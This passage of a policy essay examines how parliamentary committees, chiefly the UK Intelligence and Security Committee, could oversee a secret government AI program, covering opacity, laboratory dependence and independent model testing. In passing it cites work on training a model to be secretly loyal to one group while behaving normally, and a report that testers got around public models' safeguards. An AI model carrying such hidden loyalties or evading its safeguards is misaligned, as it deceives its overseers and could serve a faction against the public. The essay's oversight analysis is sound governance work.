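| Can the committee warn parliament? | In a report that the Prime Minister can cut | By a two-thirds vote of members present | Only if the minister does not advise that the report would reveal protected information |

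The German panel would cope best, mainly because it would not have to argue about what counts as an operation. However, the ally could keep much of the program hidden from the panel by refusing to let it be disclosed. The British committee would depend most on ministers, who could let it see nearly everything or very little.

Judging by the cloud inquiry, if the ISC investigated a secret AI program and was alarmed, it could send the Prime Minister a closed report, and the Prime Minister could tell Parliament that the report had arrived without mentioning the alarm. Members could threaten to publish a mostly redacted report, which would at least show that something was wrong. That threat would be weaker if the program's existence were secret.

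### Why AI is harder to oversee than other secret work

A committee investigating an ordinary intelligence decision looks for the papers that explain it. The ISC noticed the change in the assessments of Khan because analysts had written both versions down. A model may rank him first in March and tenth in July without producing any reliable record of why, so a committee with the full file would see that the ranking changed but not the reason. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) identifies this opacity, often called the "black box", as a danger to people's rights even when the government uses AI openly.

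In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, an American law professor and former White House lawyer, argues that national security work is already a black box to the public and that AI places a second one inside it. Legislators and courts struggle to see what the agencies are doing, and the agencies' own officials may not understand how their AI systems reach a result. This weakens the usual method of parliamentary oversight, in which members question the officials in charge. An agency head can answer every question honestly and still mislead the committee because nobody has explained, or can explain, the model to him.

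Secrecy also excludes the outsiders who find faults in public models. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a June 2026 exchange in which a peer told the Lords that the AI Security Institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable 5 before their launch, and that Anthropic had released Fable 5 anyway. The minister did not address the claim directly, but Parliament could debate it because the models were public. If the hypothetical model were tested, perhaps only the laboratory and a few officials would know.

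The people who best understand the model would work for the laboratory. The engineer's account of the incident would pass through the laboratory's managers, the ministry and perhaps the agency before reaching a committee, and each could leave something out without lying. In the affair of the American search terms, information stopped inside a single service. In a secret AI program, it would also have to pass from a company to the state, and the company would have a contract to protect.

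In her 2020 article *Secrecy Surrogates*, Deeks suggested that technology companies and foreign allies can sometimes restrain secret government activity when legislators and courts cannot. A company might refuse to build something, or an ally might insist on legal safeguards before sharing data. In the hypothetical program, however, the company and the ally are both partners with an interest in its success.

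Their help can also disappear quickly. In the same Lords debate, a peer said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off access to Mythos and Fable for anyone who was not an American citizen. Others said that the models had then become unavailable worldwide. A British program that relied on an American laboratory or American data could be cut off by a similar order, and a committee assessing the program's value would need to know about that risk before the money was spent.

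**Speed.** According to Narayan, the AI Security Institute found that the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. At that rate, the length grows more than fivefold between yearly reports. The ISC published its latest annual report more than eight months after the period it covered, long enough for that length to triple.

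That comparison is a little unfair, because committees learn things well before they publish. But the members' approval could still go out of date. They might accept a model that sorts messages for an analyst, and six months later the laboratory might supply a version that breaks into networks on its own. An agency could call this an upgrade and see no need to tell the committee.

### What might reach inside the model?

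Deeks has proposed borrowing from the American rules on covert action. Her Lawfare article *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023) discusses requiring the president to approve the riskiest uses of AI and notify Congress. A British version would require the Prime Minister to approve the hypothetical program and tell the ISC that it existed, so the committee would not have to guess what to ask for. Germany's duty to report important events comes close, but it lets the government decide which events are important. It would work better to list the events that must be reported, such as the start of training, a serious incident or a large increase in what the model can do.

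Telling committee members about a secret AI model would not be enough, as Senator Jay Rockefeller found with the American surveillance program. They would also need help from someone who can examine the model.

*Guardrails for growth*, from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies similar gaps in British rules, including the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims, controls on training and internal use, and a power to stop. A state program would raise the same issues, and a further problem is that the government would be both customer and regulator. If Parliament exempted secret projects from a new AI safety law, the least visible models would have the fewest checks.

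*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes a more extreme risk, that someone could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person or group and to behave normally until they needed it. A secret program controlled by a few people would be a good place to try this. A committee would not discover such a loyalty by reading contracts and questioning officials. Specialists would have to test the model itself, with enough time and access to look for behaviour that its makers had tried to hide.

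German law may already let the panel have a model tested in some cases. The panel's right to data from the services' computers would presumably cover a model stored at the BND, and the panel could appoint an outside expert to test it. The panel would have no such right while the model remained at the laboratory. The British and Australian committees would have to ask the government to arrange a test.

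The AI Security Institute has the skills to run one for the ISC, whose members have access to secrets but whose staff includes few specialists, if any. But the institute is part of the government, and if the ISC ordered one, the institute might have to criticize a program that its own ministers supported. It would need a legal duty to report its results directly to the committee, and some protection for its budget if the results were unwelcome.

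### Is one small committee an advantage here?

There is a serious case for having a single committee oversee a secret AI program. Anyone who stole the weights of an advanced model could copy and run it, so a government has good reason to limit how many people know where the model is and how it works. A small committee with secure computers could receive a full account, whereas briefing the committees for defence, science, business and human rights might mean informing fifty politicians and their staff. A government would probably tell a group that large as little as possible.

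A single committee could also follow the program from the defence ministry to the laboratory and on to the agency, if its remit allowed, whereas four committees might each examine their own part and assume that another had checked the model. The ISC has some relevant expertise in Baroness Brown of Cambridge, a fellow of both the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Royal Society.

Other MPs already see the ISC as a natural recipient of AI secrets. According to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'*, a parliamentary report urged the government to publish its plans for sovereign capability, meaning technology that Britain can rely on without foreign permission. The report suggested that the government could share the details with the ISC in confidence if necessary.

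One reply is that the laboratory and the agencies could win the committee over. Its members would hear about the program mainly from people who believed in it, and few outsiders could contradict them. There are few experts, and many have ties to the companies. In the letter to Narayan, Onwurah called it a clear conflict of interest that Matt Clifford intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. A committee looking for an independent adviser on a secret model would often find similar conflicts.

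The other reply is that the government might not tell the committee. The defence ministry did something similar after February 2022, when it lost data about Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. A court order kept the affair secret until July 2025. The ministry did not tell the Commons Public Accounts Committee or the head of the National Audit Office, according to the public-sector news service WiredGov. It told one audit director about a secret matter involving a data breach, but not how many people were affected or the likely cost, and forbade the director to tell anyone else in the office. The ISC opened an inquiry into the intelligence agencies' part in the affair only after it became public.

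That case counts against relying on a single committee, but it gives little support for having several. The ministry also kept the secret from Parliament's financial watchdogs, and a defence or science committee would probably have fared no better. More committees would help if members learned of an AI program and disagreed about its dangers, because a second group could then question the first group's judgement. They would not help if none of the committees knew the program existed.

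For the hypothetical program, a small committee is the better starting point if the law obliges ministers to tell it when training begins and lets independent specialists test the model. Without those two conditions, the committee's small size mainly makes it easier for the government to keep it uninformed. If the laboratory tells nine politicians with no engineers that the incident was minor, they have no way to find out whether the engineer would agree.
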